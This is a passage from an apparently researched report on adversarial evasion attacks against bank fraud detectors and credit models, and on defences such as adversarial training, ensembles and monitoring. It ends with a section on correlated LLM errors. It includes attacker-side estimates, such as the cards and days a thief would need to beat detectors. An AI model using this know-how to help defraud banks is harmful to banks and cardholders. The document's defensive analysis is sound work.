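| Simulated, all features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, no aggregated features | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, no aggregated features | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
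| 2013 payments, all features | Random forest | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 2013 payments, all features | Neural network | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 2013 payments, a quarter of features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| 2013 payments, a quarter of features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

These averages include the early failures, so they understate how well the attack worked by the end. In the first row, the forest accepted about 15% of the first 300 payments, 88% of the last 3,000, and 75% of all 4,000.

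The two rows without aggregated features are closest to real card fraud. The forest accepted 28% of the attack's payments, compared with 26% when the thief picked values at random from the range of genuine payments, so learning from 4,000 answers added almost nothing. Against the neural network, learning raised the acceptance rate from 33% to 97%, even though both detectors had caught just over 80% of ordinary frauds.

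The contrast was even greater on the artificial data. On two of the three problems, both types of detector caught at least 99% of ordinary examples of the class standing in for fraud. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, the forests accepted 3% and 7% of the attempts, while the networks accepted 96% and 88%. A bank couldn't have predicted this difference from the detectors' accuracy on ordinary examples.

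The results on the 2013 payments are harder to interpret. The attack succeeded 87% of the time in its first 300 attempts, before it had much time to learn. The features in this dataset are principal components, which average zero, and an untrained policy's guesses probably also centre on zero. The attack's first guesses may therefore have resembled ordinary payments by luck. A policy that never learned would have been a useful control.

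As the paper describes it, the rule about extreme values refuses any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values in the training data. If 30 features varied independently, about 96% of genuine payments would have at least one such value and be refused. The rule probably covered only the features the attacker chose, because otherwise an attacker who controlled a quarter of the features could hardly have reached a 96% success rate.

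Other simplifications favour the attacker. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. The attack's own payments don't change the history of any card or shop, whereas thousands of real frauds would raise the fraud counts at the shops involved. The paper describes no update to the detector during the 4,000 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues suspect that banks adapt too slowly to stop a fast attack, but that an attack pattern may stop working after an update. Their experiment tests neither possibility. They also don't report whether a policy learned against one detector works on the other, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

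### How many cards would it take?

The results can give a rough idea of how many cards a thief would need. Suppose a bank blocks a card after its first refused payment or after three payments, whichever comes first. If the detector refuses a share q of payments, then on average:

attempts per card = 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)²

The thief always gets one attempt per card, a second only if the bank accepts the first, and a third only if the bank accepts both. With q = 0.2, the thief averages 2.44 attempts per card, so 300 attempts take about 123 cards. Suppose also that the thief can obtain 20 new cards a day. The table uses the refusal rates from the two rows without aggregated features. The three-payment limit and the daily supply are invented for illustration.

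| Detector | Attempts | Refused | Cards needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 300 | 76% | 231 | 12 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 72% | 2,945 | 147 |
| Neural network | 300 | 20% | 123 | 6 |
| Neural network | 4,000 | 3% | 1,374 | 69 |

Against the network, the thief makes the first 300 attempts in about six days, well before a bank that retrains every two weeks has to update. Label delay gives the thief more time. With weekly updates and the 17-day delay from the earlier example, the model doesn't learn about a fraud from day 1 until day 21, so the thief has about two weeks to exploit the weakness. An investigator who spots the pattern could write a blocking rule sooner.

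Against the forest, 4,000 attempts take 147 days, long enough for ten updates if the detector is updated every two weeks. The thief would use up nearly 3,000 cards and do barely better than by choosing at random. How fast an attacker can adapt therefore depends heavily on whether the detector has a weakness that is easy to find.

Slow feedback would add to these times. If the thief learns each day's results only the next morning, the thief can adjust the attack once every 26 to 49 payments in the first 300. That may not matter much, but with a delay of several weeks, the thief would be learning about a model the bank has already replaced.

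### The contest as a repeated game

In *FRAUD-RLA*, only the attacker learns, but a much older line of research treats both sides as players in a game. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns the attacker a cost for each change and a gain for getting past the classifier. The attacker makes the lowest-cost change that works, if it costs less than the gain. For example, a thief who cuts a €300 purchase to €240 loses €60 in stolen goods, which is worth it if the bank would refuse the larger purchase but accept the smaller one.

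The classifier can then work out what the attacker will do. For each input x′ that it might see, it calculates:

chance that a malicious input arrives as x′ = sum of the chances of all malicious inputs that the attacker would leave as, or turn into, x′

Suppose 2% of frauds start as €240 purchases, and another 10% start as €300 purchases that thieves would cut to €240. The bank should then expect 12% of frauds to be €240 purchases, and treat such purchases with more suspicion than its past data justify.

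Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on a mailing list with 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the added words missed only 93 and blocked no genuine messages. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

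These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and the spammer knowing the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to fool it.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter respond to each other over many rounds. When the spammer attacked by adding words, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words that looked innocent, and the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam. The spammer then switched to other words. Once the old words had disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

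Fraud could follow the same cycle. If thieves buy phones until the bank's model learns to flag those purchases, they may switch to gift cards and return to phones once the model has forgotten the pattern. Testing an attack at only one later date could miss this, because an attack that fails in March might work again in June. The cycle in the spam experiment probably depended on training the filter each round on only that round's messages. A bank's model should forget more slowly if old frauds stay in its training data.

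This also differs from ordinary concept drift. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for drift allow the data to change, but not in response to the classifier. Christmas shopping changes the data whatever model the bank uses, while thieves change their behavior in response to what the bank has just blocked.

The simulation by Paladini and colleagues comes closer to testing both sides' adaptation on financial data because the bank retrained its detector, but the thieves never changed their method. A fuller test would put a learning attacker such as *FRAUD-RLA* against a detector that retrains with realistic label delays. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues proposed building payment simulators for such tests.

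### What card testing shows about real thieves

Real thieves send large numbers of trial payments. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes enumeration, in which criminals use automated online purchases to guess a card's number, security code or expiry date. They do this mainly to find valid card details, rather than to learn which payments a fraud model blocks. Retraining the model may make knowledge of the old one useless, but the thieves can still use the card details they found.

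Some thieves apparently wait a long time before they use card data. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) reports, from an analysis of card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces, that between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts were linked to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. Any detailed knowledge of a bank's model would probably be out of date by then.

Criminals also adapt to simple controls. According to Visa, they spread their tests across merchants around the world so that each merchant sees too few to trigger its limits. They can do this without knowing anything about the bank's model.

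The same report mentions criminal data releases containing hundreds of thousands of accounts, so an organised group might be able to obtain the 2,945 cards in the calculation. However, the cards in such a release come from many banks, and some no longer work, so far fewer would be useful for studying any one detector.

Enumeration has increased, but losses from it have fallen. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from July to December 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier, although Visa blocked 13% more distinct attacks. Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026) states that volume rose 35% and losses fell 21.4% from January to June 2026, compared with a year earlier. Results vary by country. In Canada, the rate of enumeration fraud fell 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026, but the amount lost rose 11.7%, according to Investing News Network's *Visa Report*.

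These are Visa's own figures, and Visa sells some of the defences it credits. The fall in losses may also mean that criminals have moved elsewhere. Visa argues that stronger controls push them towards scams, in which they persuade customers to make the payments themselves. It identified nearly $1 billion in scam activity in the second half of 2025, and Nairametrics reports more than $1.4 billion for the following six months. Part of that rise could come from Visa searching harder. If the shift is real, criminals are adapting by changing the type of fraud, which attackers can't do in any of the experiments on evasion attacks.

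### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They present three case studies and conclude that researchers give too little attention to what attacks cost. In slides about the paper, Apruzzese reports that a search of the AI Incident Database found no real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

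The researchers also looked at a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,000 web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 pages that had evaded detection. This evidence comes from a working system, but fake web pages are easier to collect and inspect than payments. A payment designed with a surrogate looks like any other purchase, so a bank would have little chance of recognising the method. Fraud researchers also share few results because of confidentiality.

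Studies of network intrusion have repeated the finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews of such attacks did not consider how models change after deployment. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation. It describes the most practical attacks as blind changes, made without querying the model or knowing anything about it.

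A fraudster can also adapt without any machine learning. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of a fraudster who learns that large payments attract attention and switches to smaller, more frequent ones. *FRAUD-RLA* automates this kind of trial and error. It computes gradients for its own policy but doesn't need gradients from the bank's model, so the lack of gradient attacks doesn't rule it out. Attackers' preference for simple tactics is a better reason to doubt that fraudsters use anything like it. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card.

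### Has AI made fraudsters adapt faster?

Visa writes that attacks now "iterate faster, scale faster, and adapt faster", but it gives no figure for the speed of payment fraud. Its only figure is for ransomware, where it says AI tools have cut attack times from days to minutes.

Visa also reports a 477% increase in mentions of "AI Agent" on criminal forums. Mentions don't measure how much criminals use AI agents. The report also doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be from 100 mentions to 577 or from 100,000 to 577,000.

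The later report covers actual use. According to Nairametrics, Visa found that criminals use AI to write phishing messages, look for vulnerabilities and test payment controls, and that this speeds up existing types of fraud but hasn't created entirely new ones. Investing News Network adds that fraudsters use AI to change their tactics in real time. Neither account gives the number of cases Visa observed or how much faster the fraudsters became.

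Visa has counted past attacks and losses, but an attacker that learns to beat a detector in use at a bank is still a forecast. Lunghi and colleagues say *FRAUD-RLA* isn't ready for real systems, partly because it doesn't handle categorical features or limits on how often a thief can attempt a payment. Better AI tools might make such an attack easier to adapt, but the attacker would still need cards and have to wait just as long for the bank's responses.

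A payment network could measure how quickly fraudsters adapt. Each time it introduced a control, it could count the days until the type of fraud the control blocked returned to half its earlier level. If the typical time had fallen from 30 days to 10 since 2024, fraudsters would be adapting faster. To attribute the change to AI, the network would have to rule out other causes, such as a larger supply of stolen cards.

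## Which defences hold against unfamiliar attacks and over time?

The Italian bank's retraining on imitation frauds has probably had the broadest test of any defence in finance. The test covered attacks crafted on a surrogate model, thieves with a copy of the detector and two months of later bank transfers, but not thieves who changed their methods. Adversarial training works very well for some credit models and ruins others. The largest measured reductions in the transfer of attacks between models come from image research.

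### Adversarial training on credit data

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on past loans. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each loan:

weights = those that minimise the average over all loans of (largest error within distance e of the loan)

Finding the most damaging change to each training example would take too long, so the lender runs an attack on each batch and trains the model on the altered examples, with their correct labels. The model therefore learns to resist only the kinds of change that this attack can produce.

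*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested this defence on five datasets, including the Lending Club loans, by attacking each model directly with CAA, the two-stage attack that obeys the rules linking the columns. The table shows the percentage of bad loans each type of network caught.

| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered loans | Ordinary training, under attack | Adversarial training, unaltered loans | Adversarial training, under attack |
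|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the training, TabTransformer and RLN were almost immune to this attack, while VIME had barely improved. STG had been the most robust network before the training, but afterwards it missed most bad loans even without an attack.

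These figures must be recall, although the benchmark labels them accuracy. About 80% of the borrowers repaid, so a model that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 80%, not the 0.0% reported for TabNet. Recall ignores borrowers who repaid, so a lender could reach 100% by rejecting every application. TabTransformer's higher recall after adversarial training may have come with more false alarms, which the table doesn't show.

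Simonetto and colleagues also tested six methods of generating synthetic data to add to the training set. No method was best in every case, but the simplest often was. It combines half the features of one record with half those of another from the same class. Synthetic data helped most when the attack could change records much more than usual. On phishing data, with the distance limit set to ten times its normal value, an adversarially trained TabNet caught none of the adversarial examples without synthetic data and more than 40% with it.

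These tests show that the defence can withstand a direct attack on the finished model, but not how well it works on later loans. Simonetto and colleagues split the loans at random, so each model could learn from loans made after the ones it was tested on.

### Better probabilities, nearly the same damage

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, got a much weaker result with a small neural network that predicts credit default. Baviskar tested it against FGSM and PGD attacks that could change each standardised feature by at most 0.05, and also used PGD in training.

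| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without attack | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| AUROC under PGD | 0.658 | 0.666 |
| Calibration error under PGD | 0.081 | About 0.03 |

Adversarial training made the model slightly better at ranking borrowers in general but no better at resisting the attack. AUROC fell by about 0.077 under attack both with and without the defence. The abstract nevertheless describes the defence as recovering a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack.

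Calibration did improve. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of default and the share of borrowers who actually default. If the model predicts a 20% risk for a group of borrowers and 28% of them default, the gap is 8 points. The trained model's error under attack was lower than the ordinary model's error without an attack (0.045). Better calibration could help a lender set interest rates or reserves, even if it approves the same borrowers.

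The effect of adversarial training on expected loss is harder to judge. The attack raised expected loss from 15,071 to 15,841 units, about 5%. Baviskar reports that the defence reduced it but doesn't say by how much. Because expected loss is calculated from the model's own predictions, a lower value doesn't mean that more borrowers repaid.

Baviskar gave the attacker full access to the model and didn't test transferred attacks or later loans. Some caution is also warranted because the paper is a single-author preprint and one of its references has a placeholder instead of a number.

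### Changing the examples instead of the weights

Djilani and colleagues also designed a defence for tabular foundation models, called adversarial in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights alone and changes the context, the past loans that the lender supplies with each application:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack the loans in one part, using the other four as the context.
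3. Put the altered loans back with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then divide the context again and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Each new attack starts from the original loan, so the changes don't build up from round to round. The finished context includes bad loans that are disguised as good ones but labelled correctly, and the model can compare a new application with them.

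The researchers compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights in the usual way. Both defences used CAA with a distance limit of 0.3, and the final attack used it with a limit of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of bad loans caught.

| Defence | TabPFNv2, unaltered | TabPFNv2, under attack | TabICL, unaltered | TabICL, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 9.0 | 59.6 | 10.2 |
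| Fine-tuned weights | 62.7 | 12.0 | 54.4 | 20.4 |
| Changed context | 60.4 | 41.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |

Changing the context restored well over half of the performance each model had lost to the attack. It also had little effect on good borrowers. The share of rejected applicants who were actually bad risks fell only from 33.9% to 33.4% for TabPFNv2, and by even less for TabICL.

The best specialised networks still did much better. In the same study, an adversarially trained TabTransformer caught 69.9% of the bad loans under attack. The paper's introduction lists 81.5% for STG, but its results table lists 13.4%, which is consistent with STG's collapse in *TabularBench*.

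The main experiments attack each hardened model directly, so they don't show whether the defence also stops inputs crafted on VIME. Those inputs worked as well as a direct attack against the undefended foundation models. A lender could replace the context every week without retraining anything, and this might weaken old attacks. Attacks crafted with one sample of loans were much weaker against a model with another sample. But replacing the context probably wouldn't stop attacks crafted on VIME, because they never depended on it.

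### Why different architectures can share a weakness

If a bank combines several models, an attacker usually has to fool more than one of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) explains that the attack must then exploit weaknesses the models share. Choosing different architectures doesn't necessarily reduce these shared weaknesses, as the 94% transfer rate between the two models in *Foe for Fraud* suggests.

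In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trace the weaknesses that different models share to the training data. They build on the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that models learn patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to change. If a bank's random forest and neural network both learn that small payments are usually legitimate, a thief can exploit this in either model by keeping payments small.

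Researchers have therefore tried to train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. An early method called ADP, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trains image models to rank the wrong answers differently. If the picture shows a dog, one model might rank "cat" as the next most likely answer, while another ranks "horse" next. An attack that pushes the first model towards "cat" may then fail on the second. ADP can't help a fraud detector that chooses between "fraud" and "honest", because each case has only one wrong answer.

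The diversity training in the other 2019 paper, called GAL, reduces the cosine similarity between the models' gradients. In the earlier linear example, the surrogate's weights were (2, −1, 0.5). A second model with weights (1, 2, 0) would have a cosine similarity of zero with it. With e = 0.5, FGSM on the first model would change the second model's score as follows:

fall in the second model's score = 0.5 × (1 − 2 + 0) = −0.5

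The attack would raise the second model's fraud score, making that model more likely to catch the payment. But the models treat the second feature in opposite ways, and if the features are independent, at least one model must be wrong about it. With only a few features to choose from, a bank may have to give up accuracy to get models that disagree. The method also needs gradients, which forests don't have.

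### Training on each other's weaknesses

DVERGE targets the shared patterns more directly. Suppose an ensemble contains networks A and B. DVERGE slightly alters a picture of a dog until one of B's inner layers responds as it would to a cat, then trains A to recognise the altered picture as a dog. A learns not to rely on the patterns that changed B's response. The two networks alternate between these roles. With more networks, each one trains on the altered pictures from all the others.

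Yang and colleagues tested how often attacks transfer between members of an ensemble, using small colour images. Among attacks that fooled one member of a DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% also fooled another member. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP and more than 80% between two members of a GAL ensemble. The ADP paper had reported that its method significantly reduced transfer. That may be true compared with ordinary training, but a lot of transfer clearly remained.

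DVERGE lets each network keep its own weaknesses so that it can stay accurate on ordinary images. This works against an attacker who has only a surrogate model. An attacker with access to all the networks could attack their combined answer, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding adversarial training to defend against this. But adversarial training may undo some of the diversity between the networks, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that it makes image models more alike in what they are sensitive to.

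It is unclear how much of the reduction would carry over to payments. An image contains thousands of small patterns, so each network can rely on a different set. A thief may control only the amount, the hour and the shop, and a network that ignored all three would probably miss a lot of fraud.

An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which models an ensemble contains. *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (2018) found that attacks crafted on one ensemble transferred better to another when the two shared more models. Extra models that the target didn't contain made no difference. If this also holds for fraud models, an attacker could build a large surrogate ensemble, and guessing some of its members wrong would barely weaken the attack.

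### Cascades and random choice

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) detects Android malware using several neural networks with different weaknesses, arranged in a fixed order. The first network classifies the app if a condition is met, such as its confidence being high enough, and otherwise passes the app to the next one. The last network classifies any app that the earlier ones have not.

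The researchers argue that averaging the models' scores helps an attacker who can see the average, because the attacker can tell whether each small change moved the score in the right direction. In a cascade, a small change may switch the decision to a network that responds quite differently. All the networks have the same architecture and differ only in how the researchers trained them.

DeepTrust, a malware detector, won a 2025 competition in which no system could flag more than 1% of harmless apps. It beat the next-best entry by up to 266% when attackers changed the features, and by up to 217% when they changed the apps. These margins are relative, so 266% could mean detecting 73% of altered malware where the other system detects 20%. The attackers knew the features and had unlimited access to the system's scores, but they didn't know its full design. An attacker who knew the design might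 steer an app towards the network that was easiest to fool, because only one network makes the final decision. The competition tests drift over time in a separate track, but that track doesn't show whether an old attack would still work on a later version of a system.

DeepTrust always sends the same app to the same network. A bank could instead choose a model at random for each payment, so that an attacker wouldn't know which one to fool. Choosing at random between XGBoost and TabTransformer would catch about 31% of the Lending Club loans altered to fool XGBoost, while rejecting any loan that either model flagged would catch at least 51%. Random choice would catch only about 12% of inputs crafted on VIME, because XGBoost and TabTransformer are both weak against them.

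Choosing between models at random also gives an attacker a reason to try again. If a payment fools only one of two models, it has a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt and an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three. The bank could avoid this by permanently assigning each card to one model, but a thief with several cards would still have several chances. A lender that chose models at random could also give two identical applicants different answers, with no reason it could explain to them.

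### Watching for strange inputs and repeated attempts

Before the model scores an application, a lender can check that it obeys the rules linking its columns. In *TabularBench*, the system rejects any input that breaks a rule. This stops careless attackers, such as one who changes the monthly instalment without changing the loan. It doesn't stop the CAA attack, which obeys the rules, or a thief who chooses real amounts and times and leaves the bank to calculate everything else.

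*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* describes a defence that adds new rules by creating extra columns from combinations of existing ones. An attacker who doesn't know about the extra columns is likely to make them inconsistent with the existing ones. An applicant can't do this if the lender calculates the extra columns itself, but a change to the income might still flip one of them and alter the score in a way the applicant didn't expect. An attacker who learns about the columns can include them in the surrogate.

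The same review describes a network-intrusion detector with three models. One uses features the attacker can change directly, another uses features that depend on those, and the third uses features the attacker can't change. For a card payment, the third model might use only the card's earlier history. A thief couldn't lower that model's score for the current payment by choosing a different amount or shop, but the model would have no information about what the thief was buying.

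General detectors for unusual data were unreliable for the Italian bank and against altered share prices. Even a fairly good detector can overwhelm investigators with false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day and 50 of them are attacks. A detector that flags 80% of the attacks and 1% of the other payments would raise about 1,040 alerts, of which only 40 would be for attacks.

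Watching for repeated attempts is more promising against attackers who learn from the bank's responses. According to the review, some systems block suspicious patterns of queries. A thief who uses a new card each time is harder to spot, although thousands of similar payments might still stand out. If an attacker does all the testing on a surrogate model, the bank sees no failed attempts.

### What happens when the attacker adapts?

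Simonetto and colleagues write that only defences based on adversarial training are reliable, and that all others have failed against attackers who knew about them. They cite earlier work by Tramèr, Carlini and others on adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. These past failures are a good reason to distrust a defence tested only against standard attacks, though they can't prove that every defence without adversarial training will fail.

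Even adversarial training can look much stronger than it is. Djilani and colleagues also trained their in-context defence with CAPGD, the gradient-based first stage of CAA, and tested it against both attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each model still caught.

| Data and model | No defence, CAA | Defence trained on CAPGD, tested on CAPGD | Defence trained on CAPGD, tested on CAA |
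|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 14.7 |
| Loans, TabICL | 10.2 | 47.1 | 20.8 |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| Phishing, TabICL | 20.2 | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| Hospital, TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 63.7 | 42.5 |
| Hospital, TabICL | 30.5 | 55.5 | 50.3 |

On the phishing data, TabPFNv2 seems almost immune to the attack it trained on, but once the attacker adds the slower search, the defence improves results by less than one percentage point. Nobody designed that search to beat this defence, so an attacker who studied the defence might do even better. The defence held up well only for TabICL on the hospital data.

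A bank could object that these attackers face fewer limits than real thieves. They can test as many versions of an input as they like, whereas a thief has to use a stolen card for each attempt and can change only a few details of a payment. The random forest that accepted only 28% of a learning attacker's 4,000 payments supports this objection.

But trial costs matter only to an attacker who needs trials. The thieves in the first Italian bank study tested their transfers on a surrogate model, and 63% of their €2,500 transfers got past a random forest. Feasibility limits also vary in how much they hinder attacks. CAA satisfied every rule in the loan data and still reduced RLN's recall to zero. The reply is therefore quite convincing for card fraud by thieves with little data, but much less so for loans or for thieves who have an old bank dataset.

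A defence doesn't have to stop every attack if it makes attacks unprofitable. Suppose a stolen card costs a thief €15 and the phone it buys resells for €200. The thief breaks even if 7.5% of the purchases succeed. Cutting the success rate from 60% to 30% would halve the thief's income but leave the fraud very profitable. A bank would need to know the attacker's costs before deciding that a weak defence was good enough.

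### How to test a defence

Research practice leaves much of this untested. Of the 53 studies of attacks on tabular models in the 2025 review, 15 measured transfer and 19 tried any defence, usually just one. A bank or lender could get a much better answer from its own data:

1. **Put the data in date order.** Train the model on older payments, using only the labels the bank had at the time, and attack it on newer ones.
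2. **Use several surrogates.** Include a neural network, a forest, and a model with older data and different features. Report the result for each, because an average can hide the one that works.
3. **Make only feasible changes.** Alter the raw payment or application and recalculate the other features. Submit the same cases unaltered and with random changes for comparison.
4. **Let the attacker respond.** Add the defence to the surrogates, and include an attack method that the defence didn't train on.
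5. **Retrain at the real interval.** After each update, repeat the old attacks, including those that failed, and craft new ones. Run them on an unchanged copy of the model as well.
6. **Hold false alarms constant.** Set each model's threshold so that it flags the same number of honest customers, then compare how many attacks it catches.
7. **Count the money.** Add up the losses from missed attacks, the cost of false alarms and the cost of running the defence.

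The last step is rare. The review found only one study that measured success by how much money the bank lost.

Money also determines where the threshold should be. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should flag a payment when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + loss from a missed fraud)

If a false alarm costs €10 and a missed fraud costs €300, the bank should flag any payment with a fraud probability above 3.2%, which is the false-alarm cost divided by the sum of the two costs. Baviskar's paper prints the formula with the missed-fraud cost in the numerator, which would give a threshold of 97%. The study also finds thresholds by trying many values and comparing their costs, which avoids the mistake.

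A defence that causes more false alarms costs money every day but saves money only when someone attacks. Suppose it prevents €4,000 of losses on a day with an attack but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. With 100,000 honest payments a day, that adds 100 false alarms, which cost €1,000 a day at €10 each. The defence saves money overall only if attacks occur on more than one day in four, and the bank has to estimate how often they occur from its own fraud records.

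## Could one attack affect many institutions at once?

One attack could fool many institutions at once if they use the same model, or models built from the same data or code. Financial firms are buying more of their AI from outside suppliers, and a few companies provide much of it. But most research on whether different models make the same mistakes covers ordinary errors. Supervisors have mainly tracked who supplies the models, which doesn't show whether the same altered input would fool those models.

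### How firms come to share a weakness

| What firms share | Example | Why one attack might work on several firms |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor | Ten banks rent the same fraud score | Similar payments get similar scores at every bank |
| A base model | Two funds adapt the same language model to read news | Adapting the model may leave its original weaknesses in place |
| A data supplier | Several funds buy the same news feed | An altered headline reaches all of them |
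| Open-source code | Traders calculate features with the same library | The same price change alters every model's input in the same way |
| Training data | Lenders learn from the same credit records | Their models may rely on the same easily changed patterns |

A shared news feed can carry an attack to firms whose models have nothing in common, but the attack still has to fool each model. A shared base model is more likely than a shared feed to make the firms' models alike. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the possibility that every model adapted from one base might fail in the same way, unless the firms adapting it fixed the problem, and called for research on how far this happens.

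The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and user-facing applications. The last three layers matter much more for evasion attacks than the first two. A cloud outage could stop many firms' models at once, but it wouldn't make them misjudge the same payment.

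### Ten banks and one attack

Suppose a thief tries the same altered payment at ten banks and has a 30% chance of fooling each one. If the outcomes are independent:

chance of fooling at least one bank = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

chance of fooling all ten = 0.3¹⁰ = about 6 in a million

If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the payment fools either every bank or none, so both chances are 30%. The table also includes a case in which six banks rent the same model and always give the same answer, while the other four are independent.

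| | All independent | Six share a model | All share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bank fooled | 97% | 83% | 30% |
| At least six fooled | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| All ten fooled | 0.0006% | 0.24% | 30% |
| Expected number fooled | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A thief who needs only one success would prefer the banks' decisions to be independent, and so would a supervisor who worries about many banks losing money on the same day. The average acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the cases, because each bank accepts 30% of such payments in all of them.

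The expected number is the same only if the thief attacks all ten banks whatever happens at the first. A thief could try one bank and continue only if the payment gets through. With a shared model, this takes an average of 3.7 payments for the same average of three successes, so 81% of the payments work. With independent banks, the first result doesn't help the thief predict the others, and only 30% work. Testing is therefore far more useful to the thief when banks share a model. If the vendor sells the model openly, the thief may be able to test it without sending a payment to any bank.

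### Monoculture without an attacker

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even without a shock such as an attack. Firms that share an algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

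In an invented example, two firms do worse by sharing an algorithm than by using separate managers who are each less accurate. Each firm hires one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 10% of the time and last 30% of the time. The first firm hires the top-ranked applicant and the second firm hires the next, so one of them gets the good applicant 70% of the time. Each manager ranks the good applicant first only 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time. But if the first manager makes a mistake, the second may not repeat it, so one of the firms gets the good applicant 81% of the time.

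Other theorists are less worried. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or their own interests, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to welfare in such markets. It does not establish how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

These results are only a loose guide to fraud. In hiring, the firms' choices can overlap only so much because a good applicant can take just one job, whereas a thief can use the same trick on all ten banks.

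### Do models with shared parts make the same errors?

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether sharing components leads decision-makers to fail the same people, and found that sharing training data made this worse. Models can also fail together because a case is hard, but *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that difficulty explains only part of the pattern. Even on cases that two dermatologists had both got wrong, the models' results were more alike than chance would predict. It is therefore hard to tell from shared failures alone what caused them.

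Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest of these studies of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
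| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met might choose the same one.

Kim and colleagues estimated that, on Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Buying the best model from each of several vendors may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

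A buyer may not know that two products are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

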